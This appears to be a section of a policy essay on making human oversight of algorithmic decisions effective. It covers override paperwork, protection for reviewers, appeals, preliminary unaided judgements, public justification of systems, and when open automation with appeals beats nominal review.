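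A short menu of options can improve decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites research in which people decided some tasks more accurately when they had to choose from a set of answers the system proposed. To show that a menu is too short, the tester should therefore look for real cases in which the missing option would have been right.

### Equal paperwork and protection for overrides

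An employer can make agreeing with the AI and overriding it require equal paperwork by asking for a reason in every case or in none. Asking for none saves time, but it removes the explanations that could reveal a faulty system. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words. At three minutes each, reasons for office B's 50 overrides take two and a half hours, while reasons for all 1,000 decisions would take 50 hours. Staff who have to write that much may paste in the same sentence every time. Requiring reasons for all overrides and a random tenth of agreements would take just over seven hours, but would only partly correct the imbalance.

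The benefit may be small where paperwork is not the main deterrent to overriding. In the earlier example with O = 3, F = 1 and k = 0.2, removing the paperwork lowers the override threshold only from 80% to 75%. Equal paperwork did not increase releases again at ICE's New York office after the 2022 settlement.

Protecting staff who override in good faith, as the EU's untested platform-work rules do, would do more to reduce fear. Its effect on wrong decisions would depend on the office. They would fall from 36 to 20 if protection led office C's staff to act like office B's, but rise from 95 to 140 if it led office A to double its random overrides.

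An employer should therefore test its reviewers before encouraging them to override more. It could also limit the protection to people who had opened the relevant documents and recorded a reason before anyone knew the outcome. This would still protect some honest but bad judgement, which the employer would need to correct through training or by moving people to other work.

### Appeals and deciding first

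Independent appeals reserve human time for disputed cases. They can correct many errors, as the Medicare Advantage reversals suggest, although insurers made those reversals themselves. But most of the denials went unchallenged, because a person harmed by an error has to notice it, gather evidence and wait, sometimes at the risk of a large bill.

Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, since hardly anyone appeals a decision that wrongly favoured them. An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. The EDPS warns that such sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and misses people outside the sample unless the organisation uses the findings to look for similar cases.

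Deciding before seeing the AI's output has some experimental support. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people worked with an algorithm, and mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had first read the scan unaided. The main drawback is the time it takes. At ten minutes each, 1,000 unaided assessments take about 167 hours, and the organisation may have bought the system to avoid that work.

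Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation also suits some jobs better than others. A radiologist can look at a scan and form an opinion. The EDPS notes that people who assess creditworthiness or job performance often have no natural baseline for an independent judgement, so their first answer may be little better than a guess. Urgent decisions may leave no time for a preliminary judgement.

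### Should the institution justify the system first?

Even good reviewers can make a bad system look acceptable. Green argues that if reviewers corrected all the errors of an unjust surveillance tool, its critics would find it harder to argue that it shouldn't be used at all. He would therefore require a public agency to justify its choice of system before any employee has to oversee it.

The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose. Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. He would rely mainly or solely on the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the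 algorithm helped them.

Green wants agencies to run these experiments before adopting an algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. Agencies would keep monitoring after adoption, because people's use of an algorithm can change, as it did in Kentucky. The experiments could show whether professionals notice errors, but they would be less good at measuring fear of displeasing a manager, because volunteers in a laboratory don't face that risk.

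The agency would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For US state and federal agencies, he suggests a process like notice-and-comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and responds to the public's comments.

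That process can be very slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent revision to a US air-quality standard in which changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. If every software update needed the same process, agencies might keep using a faulty version because replacing it was too much trouble.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. An update would need a new public process only if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. ICE's removal of the release recommendation would probably require one, while correcting a misspelled menu would not. One audit could cover many decisions, so it would take less work than reviewing each one. However, an audit of the software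 alone would not show whether staff could safely disagree with its recommendations.

External review of an institution can be nominal too. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group. The EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

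### When open automation is better

Office A would make fewer mistakes if it dismissed its reviewers, since the system makes 50 errors alone and the office makes 95 with them. Suppose it automates the decision, tells applicants it has done so, and pays independent staff to hear appeals. If 30 of the 50 errors are wrongful refusals, half of those applicants appeal, and the staff correct all 15, then 35 wrong decisions remain. Office B should keep its reviewers, because it makes only 20 errors with them.

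Open automation may therefore be better than nominal review if the decision follows clear rules, testing shows that the system is accurate and that reviewers add nothing, and an appeal can undo the harm quickly. Applicants would know what they were challenging, and they would regain legal protections that apply only when no person takes part. European law restricts open automation for significant decisions but allows it in some circumstances.

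Automation also removes people who might notice a sudden fault, so the organisation would still need a few skilled staff to work through sampled cases without the AI's help. Those staff would need to be able to suspend the system if they found a problem.

Accuracy and a right of appeal are not enough if the harm comes before the appeal. Someone wrongly refused a discount on a bus pass can be refunded a month later, but a defendant wrongly kept in jail for that month may already have lost his job. A person with the time and freedom to change an automated bail decision would therefore need to review it before it took effect.
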